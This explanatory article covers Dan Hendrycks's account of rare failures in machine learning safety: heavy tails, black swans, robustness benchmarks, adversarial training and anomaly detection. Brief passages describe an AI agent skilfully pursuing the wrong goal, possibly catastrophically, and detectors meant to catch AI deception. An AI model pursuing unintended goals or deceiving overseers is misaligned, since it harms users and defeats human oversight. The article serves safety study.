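# Long tails and black swans in machine learning safety: Dan Hendrycks's account of rare failures

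## What Hendrycks and his coauthors mean by long tails and black swans

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Engineers usually judge these programs by their average score on test cases. Since 2021, Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued with several coauthors that this average is a poor guide to safety, because the worst damage tends to come from rare or extreme situations, some of which nobody foresaw. Hendrycks takes his terms for these situations partly from statistics and partly from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability.

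Most of the account is in two papers. One is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for technical researchers. Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. For each problem, the paper gives a motivation and some directions that researchers could take up within a few years. It defines ML safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

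The agenda has four areas. Robustness means building systems that withstand hazards, which are sources of danger with the potential to cause harm. Monitoring means spotting hazards in time. Alignment means trying to give systems goals that match human values, so that the systems themselves are less dangerous. Systemic safety deals with hazards in the surroundings, such as insecure software or poor decisions by the institutions in charge. Hendrycks and his coauthors use a wet floor as an analogy. Drying the floor with a fan is systemic safety, and a warning sign that people heed is monitoring. Robustness is the ability to withstand a slip, as a young adult can do better than a frail one. Black swans and tail risks come under robustness.

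A year later, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign kept the four areas and turned to existential risk, or x-risk, which is a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They thought AI safety research lacked a grounded way of discussing risk, so they borrowed one from industries that already run dangerous systems. They meant the paper as a guide for safety researchers and anyone who has to evaluate their work, and included a worksheet for researchers to analyse how their own papers bear on existential risk. The paper also defines a tail risk plainly, as a low-probability risk that can have large consequences.

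### Thin tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values are. For safety, the important property of a tail is how quickly events become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose that every accident of some type does at least 1 unit of harm, and that the probability of harm greater than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−1.5).

When x is 100, the probability is 0.001, so one accident in a thousand does more than 100 units of harm. The mean harm is 3 units, and about four accidents in five do less than that. Integrating x times its probability density, 1.5x^(−2.5), from 100 upwards gives the part of the mean that comes from accidents above 100. This is 3 × 100^(−0.5), or 0.3 units. So 0.1% of the accidents account for 10% of the expected harm, and those accidents do 300 units of harm on average.

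If harm instead followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean of 3 units and a standard deviation of 1, the worst 0.1% of accidents would begin at about 6.1 units and account for only about 0.2% of the expected harm. An accident of 100 units would lie 97 standard deviations above the mean, so it would practically never happen.

The first distribution has a heavy tail and the second a thin one. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, describes the difference by how a very bad total comes about. On a bell curve, it is more likely to come from several bad events than from one extreme event. Two separate deviations of three standard deviations have a probability of about 1.8 in a million, while a single deviation of six has a probability of about one in a billion. In the heavy-tailed example, a single extreme event is the more likely cause. One accident above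 200 has a probability of about 0.035%, while two in a row above 100 have a probability of one in a million.

The 1.5 in the formula is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent gives a heavier tail. With a minimum harm of 1 and an exponent α above 1, the mean harm is α/(α − 1).

| Exponent | Accidents above 100 | Mean harm | Share of expected harm from accidents above 100 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
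| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.01% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 10% | infinite |
| 1.1 | about 1 in 160 | 11 | 63% | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | infinite | undefined | undefined |

As the exponent falls, the variance becomes infinite before the mean does. The variance depends on the square of each harm, and once the exponent falls to 2, the squares grow too fast for the shrinking probabilities to keep their sum finite. The same thing happens to the mean at an exponent of 1. An infinite mean is an idealisation, because the number of people who can be harmed is limited. In practice, it means that the average depends almost wholly on the largest events, including ones that nobody has yet seen. The exponent of 1.5 was also chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not measured from AI accidents.

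Heavy tails also make it harder to estimate the mean from past observations. Someone who records a thousand accidents from the worked example has a 37% chance of seeing none above 100, and would then estimate the mean at about 2.7 instead of 3. Taleb calculates that 30 observations from a normal distribution give about as good an estimate of the mean as 567 to 737 observations from a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, depending on how skewed it is. With an exponent of 1.25, more than half a million observations are needed.

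### Five kinds of hazard

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues list five abstract hazards:

- Known unknowns are hazards that people have identified but understand only in part.
- Unknown unknowns are hazards that nobody has identified.
- Emergence covers hazards that appear when a system grows or when its parts come together, and that are absent from smaller versions and from the parts alone.
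- Long tails are unusual or extreme events from a long-tailed distribution.
- Adversaries and deception cover any person, system or force that aims to attack, subvert or deceive.

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not claim that their list of five hazards is complete, and they mention turbulence and feedback loops as hazards outside it. The five also overlap. A behaviour that emerges unexpectedly in a large model is at first an unknown unknown, and becomes a known unknown once somebody detects it. An attacker can cause a long-tail event, or wait for one and strike while defenders are busy. This overlap is unavoidable because the list sorts hazards by several properties at once. Emergence concerns where a hazard comes from, adversaries concern intent, and the two sorts of unknown concern what people know.

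Their example of the overlap is the stock market crash of 1987. The crash was a long-tail event regardless of who was watching, because how far prices fell is a fact about the market. Whether it was an unknown unknown depended on the observer, since it was a known unknown to a prescient few and an unknown unknown to almost everybody else. An engineer can therefore face a heavy tail without surprises, as an insurer of buildings in an earthquake zone does, or be surprised by something trivial.

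### Rare inputs and extreme harms

These papers use "long tail" for both unusual inputs that a system has to interpret and extreme outcomes. In their section on robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues apply the phrase to stop signs, which a self-driving car may encounter tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt. A few lines later they apply it to the 2008 financial crisis and to COVID-19. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "long-tail risks" for extreme consequences, including speculative long-term ones.

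Rare inputs and severe harm can occur separately. Suppose a program that recommends drug doses in hospitals receives the record of a patient with a combination of conditions that no doctor on the ward has seen before. The program returns an error, and a nurse looks up the dose by hand. The input is extremely rare, but the only harm is a few lost minutes. Now suppose the vendor sends out a faulty update that doubles the dose of a common drug, and thousands of hospitals install it on the same night. The harm is enormous, even though the patients are typical and the program has handled inputs like theirs many times.

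Rare inputs can add up to a thin-tailed total. If ten thousand different oddities each cause one dented bumper, and the dents are independent, the yearly bill will be large but quite predictable. A long tail of inputs consists of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A heavy tail of harms is a distribution in which extreme events account for much of the total. To get from the first to the second, one must also explain how a single mistake could do great damage or how many mistakes could happen together. For driving, that explanation is short, because misreading one sign can kill someone, and this may be why Hendrycks and his coauthors conflate the two.

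Hendrycks and his coauthors cite Taleb's 2020 book when they discuss the impact of long-tail events. Taleb uses the term "fat tails" instead of "long tails" or "heavy tails", which he finds ambiguous.

### Where the black swan comes from

Taleb gave the term "black swan" its present sense. Europeans had seen millions of white swans and believed that all swans were white, until a single sighting in Australia proved them wrong. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And people make up explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the 1987 stock market crash and the spread of the Internet.

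The first condition raises the question of whose expectations count. In a footnote to a later edition of the same prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake that readers make. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. The 2020 book makes the same point using a turkey and a butcher. On this view, the 1987 crash was a black swan for most investors but not for the few who, as Hendrycks and colleagues remark, saw it coming.

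Taleb also insists that black swans are different from fat tails. Black swans come from incomplete knowledge, and fat tails only magnify their consequences. He calls large, rare events that are consistent with a known distribution grey swans. In the worked example, a harm of 10,000 units happens once in a million accidents. It would be a grey swan to somebody who had fitted the right curve to the accidents, but a black swan to somebody who had assumed a bell curve.

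Because nobody can list black swans in advance, he advises becoming robust to errors, which is easier than predicting better. One can often tell that a structure is fragile without knowing which shock will break it. Hendrycks and his coauthors adopt this preference by classing black swans as a robustness problem, though they also ask for benchmarks that simulate extreme events. These positions are consistent if the model counts as an observer, since an event in a test may still be a black swan to the model even though the engineers anticipated it.

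### The textbook's version

Hendrycks treats the terms most fully in his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which defines tail events as rare events that have a considerable impact. They need not be bad, and his examples include the Internet and ChatGPT as well as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. His working definition of a black swan is a tail event that most people had little chance of predicting. A large earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people there expect one eventually.

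This definition is looser than Taleb's. Taleb defines a black swan relative to each observer, while Hendrycks in effect counts any event that most people did not expect, so COVID-19 qualifies even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. The chapter does not use the looser sense consistently. It also states that nobody can put specific defences in place against black swans because, by definition, nobody can predict their nature, and on the book's website Hendrycks describes them as "essentially unpredictable unknowns". If a minority foresaw an event, planners can find those people and act on what they know, for instance by stocking protective equipment before a pandemic, but they can take only general precautions against an event that nobody foresaw.

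The book also leaves "long tail" ambiguous. One of its examples of a long-tailed distribution is earthquake magnitudes, where the trouble comes from the few largest earthquakes. Another is word frequencies. Language programs have plenty of examples of the most frequent words, such as "the" and "I", but have difficulty with the many words that hardly ever occur.

The chapter is more useful on planning. In one of its graphs, adding a single event with an impact of 10,000 to a large set of small ones raises the mean from about 4 to about 14, while the median stays near 3. Anyone who plans for the typical case will therefore miss most of the risk. Rare events also make cost-benefit analysis less reliable. Hendrycks imagines a bet that pays $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and costs the player $10,000 in the remaining one, for an expected gain of about $5. If the loss comes up three times in 1,000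 instead, the bet has an expected loss of about $15. Few people could tell those two probabilities apart from experience, and nobody could do so for an event that has never happened.

He concludes that planners should look at extremes as well as averages, as a person should before wading a river that is four feet deep on average. They cannot script a response to an event whose form they do not know, but they can "plan to plan" by settling beforehand who will meet and how they will decide. They should also distrust the wish to wait for more data, which he calls the delay fallacy. Waiting is often sensible when tails are thin, but when tails are heavy, most new observations are of ordinary events and give no information about the extremes. Planners also remain exposed to those extremes while they wait. For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, especially for a technology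 too new to have had its rare accidents.

Deliberate effort can turn some black swans into known unknowns. Hendrycks recommends horizon scanning, which means watching for threats before they arrive, and red teaming, in which a group tries to misuse or sabotage a system to find its weaknesses. He advises being especially alert when systems are new, complex or so tightly connected that one failure can set off others.

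Hendrycks's most demanding suggestion is that developers of a technology with possible tail events should need evidence that it is safe, not merely a lack of evidence that it is dangerous, just as nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded before declining to play Russian roulette. He concedes that evidence of safety may be impossible to find. Taken strictly, the rule would therefore forbid almost any new technology, including those whose tail events turn out well. Cost-benefit analysis might have set a limit, but he has just called it unreliable. In practice he asks only that developers deploy systems more slowly and give them no more power than their tasks require. He applies the same caution to hurried fixes, such as spraying sulphur particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which might have harmful tail events of their own.

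## Why learned systems fail on rare inputs, and the proposed remedies

Hendrycks and colleagues base their explanation of rare failures on a difference between trained models and conventional programs. A programmer can usually point to the lines of a conventional program that handle a given situation, but a trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers train a model on some cases and test it on others, so a good score shows that it handles cases like those but not how much of the world they cover. Trained models are also harder to repair. They lack the clearly separate parts that often let a programmer find and patch a fault in a conventional program, so engineers struggle to trace an error to its cause, and a short patch will not make the model free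 of errors.

This matters because even everyday things such as stop signs come in many forms. Drivers must obey some that look odd, such as one made of lights on an LED panel, but should ignore some that are easy to recognise, such as one on an open gate, on the side of a bus, or held upside down by a traffic officer. A model that becomes more likely to accept strange-looking signs may also become more likely to brake for a picture of one on a shirt. To handle both kinds of sign correctly, it has to use information about what surrounds them.

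By 2021, developers had trained models on Internet data and petabytes of driving data, but the models still failed in unusual road scenes. A hypothetical example shows why more data can help so little. Suppose 1% of the scenes a car encounters belong to 10,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in a million per scene. Another 1% belong to 10 million rarer kinds, each with a probability of one in a billion. After a million training scenes, about 1.4% of new scenes will be of a kind missing from the training data. Ten times as much data covers nearly all the one-in-a-million kinds but still misses 99% of the one-in-a-billion kinds, so the figure falls only to about 1%. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.9%.

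The calculation assumes that nothing a model learns about one kind of scene carries over to another. Real models do generalise, since they can handle new photographs, so the numbers are too pessimistic. The argument still holds as long as models generalise incompletely.

### Human-level robustness and connected systems

Hendrycks and colleagues consider human-level performance too low a target, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed that even large groups of people cope badly with extreme events. These examples are about institutions, though, and a machine as fallible as the person it replaces would not by itself make matters worse. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that future systems will operate on a larger scale, with more connections and feedback loops. For example, thousands of copies of one driving model may all misread the same sign, whereas human drivers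 misread signs on different days and for different reasons.

Hendrycks and his coauthors cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as an example of computers causing an extreme event. They write that automated trading systems overreacted to oddities in the market, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began with a large but otherwise ordinary sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account, in which a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would therefore sell faster when trading was heavier, even if panic was the cause. The program sold 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes, and buyers almost disappeared.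 Schapiro (2010), then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones share index had lost 5.5% in five minutes. At its lowest, the index was 9.16% below the previous day's close.

The trillion-dollar loss was mostly a brief fall in market value. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. By 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the sale began, the futures were nearly back to their earlier price, and the Dow closed 3.2% down. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge. They let less extreme trades stand, so people who had sold at depressed prices could still have lost heavily, according to the FOW trade-press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.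 Much of what these sellers lost went to the buyers.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading records from the day of the crash with those from the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders, the fastest automated firms, had responded to price changes in the same way as before, so it is also too simple to say that they overreacted. All the short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. The crash is better evidence that programs which work normally on their own can together produce an extreme event than that learned models misread rare inputs, because the selling program followed a fixed, hand-written rule. It took a safeguard in the exchange, outside the trading programs, to stop the crash. The market-wide circuit breakers for shares did not trigger, because the 9.16% fall was below their threshold.

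Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies will prepare for such events unprompted. A company has reason to fix failures that its customers notice, but precautions against something that has never happened are sure to cost money and may never bring a benefit. They describe how Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors, and two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The case shows that competition can make a company less careful about safety, but it is weaker evidence about unforeseeable events, because Hendrycks and colleagues blame the crashes on unsafe design choices that Boeing could have avoided. They also say that strong regulation nearly always comes after a catastrophe.

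### Competent errors

Much earlier research on robustness dealt with classification, where a model fails by mislabeling an input. A system that acts can also fail by skilfully carrying out the wrong routine, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a competent error. Their example is a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney, meaning the one in Nova Scotia. An assistant that buys a ticket to Australia does more damage than one that gets stuck on the payment page and wastes a few minutes, yet every step of the purchase looks normal. Training may never have exposed the fault. If everyone in the training data who asked for Sydney wanted Australia, the right routine and the wrong one gave the same result, and they would differ only on an unusual request. Greater skill at booking would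 not correct the mistake and could make it more harmful. A test for such errors must therefore check whether the system pursued the right goal, as well as whether it completed the task.

### Harder tests

One remedy is to test models until they fail. Hendrycks and colleagues want benchmarks with extreme distribution shifts, meaning large differences between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. They prefer "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones.

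Hendrycks had already built an early test of this type, ImageNet-C, with the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. *Machine Learning Safety*, his dissertation (Hendrycks, 2022), explains the design. ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions, including noise, blur and weather effects, to the evaluation pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers train a model on the clean photographs and test it on the corrupted ones. Because everyone uses the same corruptions, researchers can't report only the ones their own method handles best, and the large number of corruptions makes the test harder to game. In related work, Hendrycks and coauthors collected unaltered photographs that were difficult for a family of image models called ResNets. Vision Transformers also did badly on these photographs, despite their very different design.

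The corruptions in ImageNet-C leave the correct label unchanged. A blurred stop sign, for example, is still a stop sign. A model could therefore do well on the test and still brake for a stop sign printed on a shirt. The published corruptions are also hazards that somebody has already identified. Developers can prepare for them specifically, and a high score is then weak evidence of how a model will handle anything else.

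Models have improved a lot since then, but their average scores can still hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects.

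On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The best model, which Faisal (2026) identifies in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five could solve every family of questions when given several chances, so the problem was consistency more than ability. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Errors compound in the same way when someone relies on a model for a long series of steps.

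These results support the complaint about testing case by case, because a right answer to one question did not guarantee a right answer to a nearly identical one. They do not show how models handle rare inputs. The questions test everyday skills such as counting and reading, and the test does not compare common situations with unusual ones or measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. The 86% figure is also not a success rate for easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. These visual errors are closer to the stop-sign problem, although the test used general-purpose language models, not driving systems.

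Photographs do not change in response to a model's outputs, so Hendrycks and colleagues also ask for simulations in which those outputs change the model's surroundings and sudden shocks permanently alter the course of events. In a simulated market, for example, a program's selling could push down prices, and other programs could react to the fall. Developers could run thousands of versions of an event that has happened only once. But a simulation contains only the mechanisms its designers put in. If they assume that there will always be buyers, it will never produce a Flash Crash. Hendrycks and colleagues ask only that simulated events share the structure of real ones, so designers do not have to guess the next crisis in detail, but they must know which parts of that structure matter.

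### Unusual data and adversarial training

Since large quantities of data had not been enough, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest looking for more unusual data. One method is data augmentation, in which researchers alter training examples to create new ones. Hendrycks and coauthors had developed AugMix, which makes several altered copies of a picture and randomly mixes them. It made models more robust to changes in texture, context and weather. A later technique, PixMix, used fractals, patterns with intricate structure at every scale. It came close to the best available trade-off across five safety measures, while other methods did worse than ordinary training on at least one.

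Such methods usually keep the original label. They teach the model which differences to ignore, for example that a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. For a stop sign on a shirt, the model has to learn that the surroundings change what it should do. Random mixing cannot teach that, so somebody has to think of the situation first and supply suitable examples.

Adversarial training might avoid the need to think of each situation. An adversary looks for a change to the input that makes the model fail, and the model trains on the result. In the standard version, training chooses weights to minimise the average of

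max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, f is the model and L is the penalty for a mistake. The adversary picks the worst change δ of size at most ε. A model that withstands the worst change within this limit also withstands every other, including any that happens by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that work on deliberate attacks will also protect systems from rare accidents in this way.

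That protection covers only changes within the limit. Most research had used small changes to individual images, and no small change turns a roadside sign into a sign on a shirt. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise this narrow focus and ask for work on visible attacks and on types of attack that the defender does not know in advance. They say only that it may be possible to unify the two areas. Even a very broad set of attacks would cover only the rare events that resemble one of those attacks.

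### Black swans in an unchanging world

All these remedies rely on people to judge which events are possible and how bad they would be. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that such misjudgements can produce black swans. By their definition, taking some action in some situation can be a black swan if people treat it as impossible when it has a small real probability, and greatly underestimate the harm. This can happen even if the rules of the environment never change, so they object to what they call the standard view, that black swans come from a changing environment.

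Formally, let R be the true value of the outcome, which is negative, and let u(R) be its value as people perceive it. The mistake about harm is large enough if

R − u(R) < −C,

where C is a large threshold. The mistake about likelihood requires a perceived probability of zero and a true probability P that lies between zero and a small number ε. Suppose that a failure would cost 1,000 units, but engineers think it would cost 50. With C set at 500, the difference of −950 meets the condition on harm. If the failure also has a probability of one in 10,000 and the engineers have ruled it out, it is a black swan to them.

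More data of the same type does not necessarily help. Lee and colleagues prove that as people gather experience, their estimates converge on the world as they perceive it. Under the conditions of the proof, more experience does not close the gap between that world and the real one, because people perceive each new observation with the same distortion. A company that records near misses as harmless will become more confident that they are harmless as its records grow.

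The main example from Lee and colleagues is less convincing. They argue that when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008, only investors' perception of the bank changed. But a bank depends on its funders' confidence, and when some withdraw their money, the others face a different situation, so the environment did change. Lee and colleagues also prove that any black swan in a changing environment counts as one from an unchanging environment over a short enough interval, which can be a single moment. Black swans from changing and unchanging environments are therefore less distinct than they first appear.

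The objection also does little to weaken the 2021 paper, whose argument does not depend on a changing world. A stop sign on a shirt can be rare even if the mix of road scenes never changes. Lee and colleagues add a limit on the remedies, since unusual data will not help if people misjudge what it means. They also warn that once the range of possibilities includes black swans, optimising for the worst case may mean avoiding all risky activity. Adversarial training would have a similar problem if the adversary could do anything.

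### Learning from shocks

Since nobody can anticipate everything during training, Hendrycks and colleagues also want models that adapt and improve from new experiences during use. They recognise that attackers can exploit this. For example, a spam filter that learns from its users' reports can also learn from false reports sent by spammers. Adaptation also takes time, so it may be too slow for events like the Flash Crash, the worst of which was over in minutes.

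Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, treat this type of adaptation as central to AI safety. They use Taleb's word "antifragile" for a system that improves when shocked. A robust system only withstands the shock, and a resilient one recovers its earlier state. They object to testing a model only once, before release, because the environment and the attackers keep changing. They observe that users often find new ways around the safeguards of large language models within days of an update.

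Jin and Lee measure progress by the robustness gap, which is the difference in real-world results between the best possible policy for the real world and the policy that looks best in the developers' picture of the world. A system is antifragile if its average gap shrinks over time and fragile if the gap grows. To shrink the gap, they recommend regular stress tests in simulations or other safe settings, benchmarks that expand as people find new failures, and perhaps a shared public register of weaknesses.

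This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues had already asked for, and Jin and Lee describe their approach as a complement to robustness. Their main addition is that the whole community of developers should also revise its understanding of the world after each failure, whereas in the 2021 paper it is mostly the model that adapts.

Jin and Lee overstate their case when they call black swans inevitable in complex systems. The theorem they rely on shows that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that leads to catastrophe. It does not show that developers hold such a picture. Jin and Lee are more cautious about the remedy, and accept that adaptation cannot guarantee a gap of zero when the environment changes abruptly.

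Learning from shocks also requires surviving them, and when harms have a heavy tail, small shocks may reveal little about large ones. The measure can also miss hazards. Nobody knows the real-world probabilities, so Jin and Lee let developers compare their policy with the best policy for the most accurate world model they can build. If that model omits a hazard, the measured gap could shrink every year while the hazard remains as dangerous as before.

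## From rare failures to existential risk

A self-driving car that misreads a sign can kill several people, but it cannot end civilisation. Connecting rare failures to existential risk requires explaining how a mistake could become enormous and permanent. Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote little about this in the 2021 paper. In issue 167 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks explained that they had wanted to win over the wider machine learning community and feared that open talk of existential risk would put readers off. They therefore only hinted at it or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

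In the newsletter, Hendrycks connected rare failures to existential risk. He thought that AI systems might surpass people in important respects before they became highly reliable. Even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, programs had mastered the typical examples, but nobody had built one that was reliable on atypical ones. If an agent became unreliable in a novel or extreme situation, it might start to pursue the wrong thing with all its skill, which he related to competent errors. A sufficiently powerful agent could then cause an existential catastrophe.

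Unreliability alone does not make a system an existential threat, because a system that stops or acts at random is unlikely to do lasting harm on a large scale. To be an existential threat, a system would have to pursue the wrong goal skilfully and have so much power that nobody could undo the result. Errors on MNIST are evidence only about reliability, since a program that misreads a digit is not skilfully pursuing another goal.

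### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika analyse such threats with an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

Here "hazard" means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The managers of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact, and the equation is not meant for calculation.

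Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment reduces the hazards that come from the model itself, and systemic safety can act on all three factors. For example, an AI agent that controls the valves of a chemical plant might receive a combination of sensor readings it has never encountered. Robustness research would help it respond sensibly, while a monitor could hand control to an operator before the agent acted. Alignment research would make the agent less likely to put production before safety. Systemic safety would include securing the plant's network against intruders who might falsify the readings.

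Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the whole product by the ability to cope, meaning to recover from an accident. They write that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a strong AI system. Because existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, they conclude from the equation that the risk is "limitlessly great". But an infinite risk remains infinite even after a precaution removes 99% of the hazard. Taken literally, the extended equation therefore can't be used to tell whether a precaution helps or how likely a catastrophe is. It is more useful as a reminder that safety depends entirely on prevention when recovery is impossible.

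### Nines of reliability

To compare precautions, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a measure that they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99.99% is four, and 99.5% is about 2.3. Each added nine makes failure ten times less likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that no real system can be perfectly reliable. With most technologies, the remaining risk eventually becomes small enough to accept, but they argue that this never happens with existential risk, because humanity could not recover from a single failure. If an existential catastrophe follows a Poisson process, in which it is equally likely at any moment, each added nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. They infer that further nines do not bring steeply diminishing returns.

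At an annual risk r, the mean lifetime is 1/r years and the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−rt).

| Annual risk | Nines per year | Mean lifetime | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 100 years | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

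The mean lifetime does grow tenfold with each nine, but the chance of surviving a century does not. The third nine raises that chance by more than 50 percentage points, the fourth by fewer than 9, and the fifth by less than 1. Over a thousand years, the fourth nine matters much more. So the claim about returns depends on how much one cares about the distant future. For someone who values each year about 1% less than the year before, the expected value of civilisation's future equals about 50 present years at two nines, 91 at three and 99 at four, and it can never exceed 100.

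The mean is also an odd measure for writers who warn against averages. At an annual risk of 1%, the mean lifetime is 100 years, but there is a 63% chance that civilisation ends sooner, because a few very long futures pull the average up. Uncertainty about the annual risk skews the mean further. If risks of 1% and 0.01% seem equally plausible, the mean lifetime is 5,050 years, and 99% of that figure comes from the 0.01% estimate.

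Hendrycks and Mazeika call the Poisson assumption simplistic. It requires the risk to be constant and independent from year to year, but the danger from a new technology may be greatest while people are still learning to control it. An extra nine also increases the mean lifetime tenfold only if it applies to the total risk from all causes. If AI and everything else each contribute 0.1% a year, the mean lifetime is 500 years. An extra nine for AI alone raises it to about 909 years, and another raises it to about 990.

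Measuring such low failure rates is even harder. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing in this way that annual existential risk is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Engineers can run 30,000 trials of a component, but the result holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is difficult to ensure when inputs have a long tail. Nines also measure how often a system fails but not how severely, so a system that often fails harmlessly scores worse than one that fails once in a million uses and destroys a city.

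### The change in priorities

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how little research it receives) and tractability (how much progress they expected). Hendrycks and Mazeika published a similar table in 2022. The authors describe both as rough sketches.

| Problem | Importance, 2021 | Neglectedness, 2021 | Tractability, 2021 | Importance, 2022 | Neglectedness, 2022 | Tractability, 2022 |
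|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues already gave black swans two dots for importance, meaning that progress on the problem would directly reduce the risk of potential permanent catastrophes. They reserved three dots for problems where progress would reduce the risk of "more plausible" permanent catastrophes.

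By 2022, adversarial robustness was the only problem listed under robustness. But in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika still define robustness as including the ability to withstand black swans, and they treat a problem as more likely to be neglected if solving it mainly helps with black swans. In a sample worksheet, they also list black swans among the things that anomaly detection can find.

They give no reason for removing the separate entry. In a companion post, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks say that their list is incomplete and that they chose problems suited to experiments, where researchers can improve safety without also making AI more capable in general. They do not say that black swans failed to meet either of these criteria.

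The change matters because a system that detects an unusual event may still be unable to withstand it. A loan-approval program can set aside an unfamiliar application, but an autopilot in a violent storm has to keep flying the aircraft, even if it has correctly identified the storm as unlike anything in its training.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector usually gives each input or action a score for how unusual it is. If the score passes a threshold, the detector alerts a person or switches the system to a cautious fallback. Woodside and Hendrycks want detectors to catch early signs of deception by AI systems, misuse by people and unexpected new goals. They also suggest scanning hospitals for new pathogens.

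The detector has to recognise kinds of anomaly that were not in its training data. In 2021, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, detectors for large images still could not reliably identify random noise as anomalous. But in earlier work, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich had made detectors much better at spotting new kinds of anomaly by training them on varied examples of unusual data.

False alarms are another problem. If one action in a million is dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Operators who get this many warnings soon start to ignore them, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues ask for a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate.

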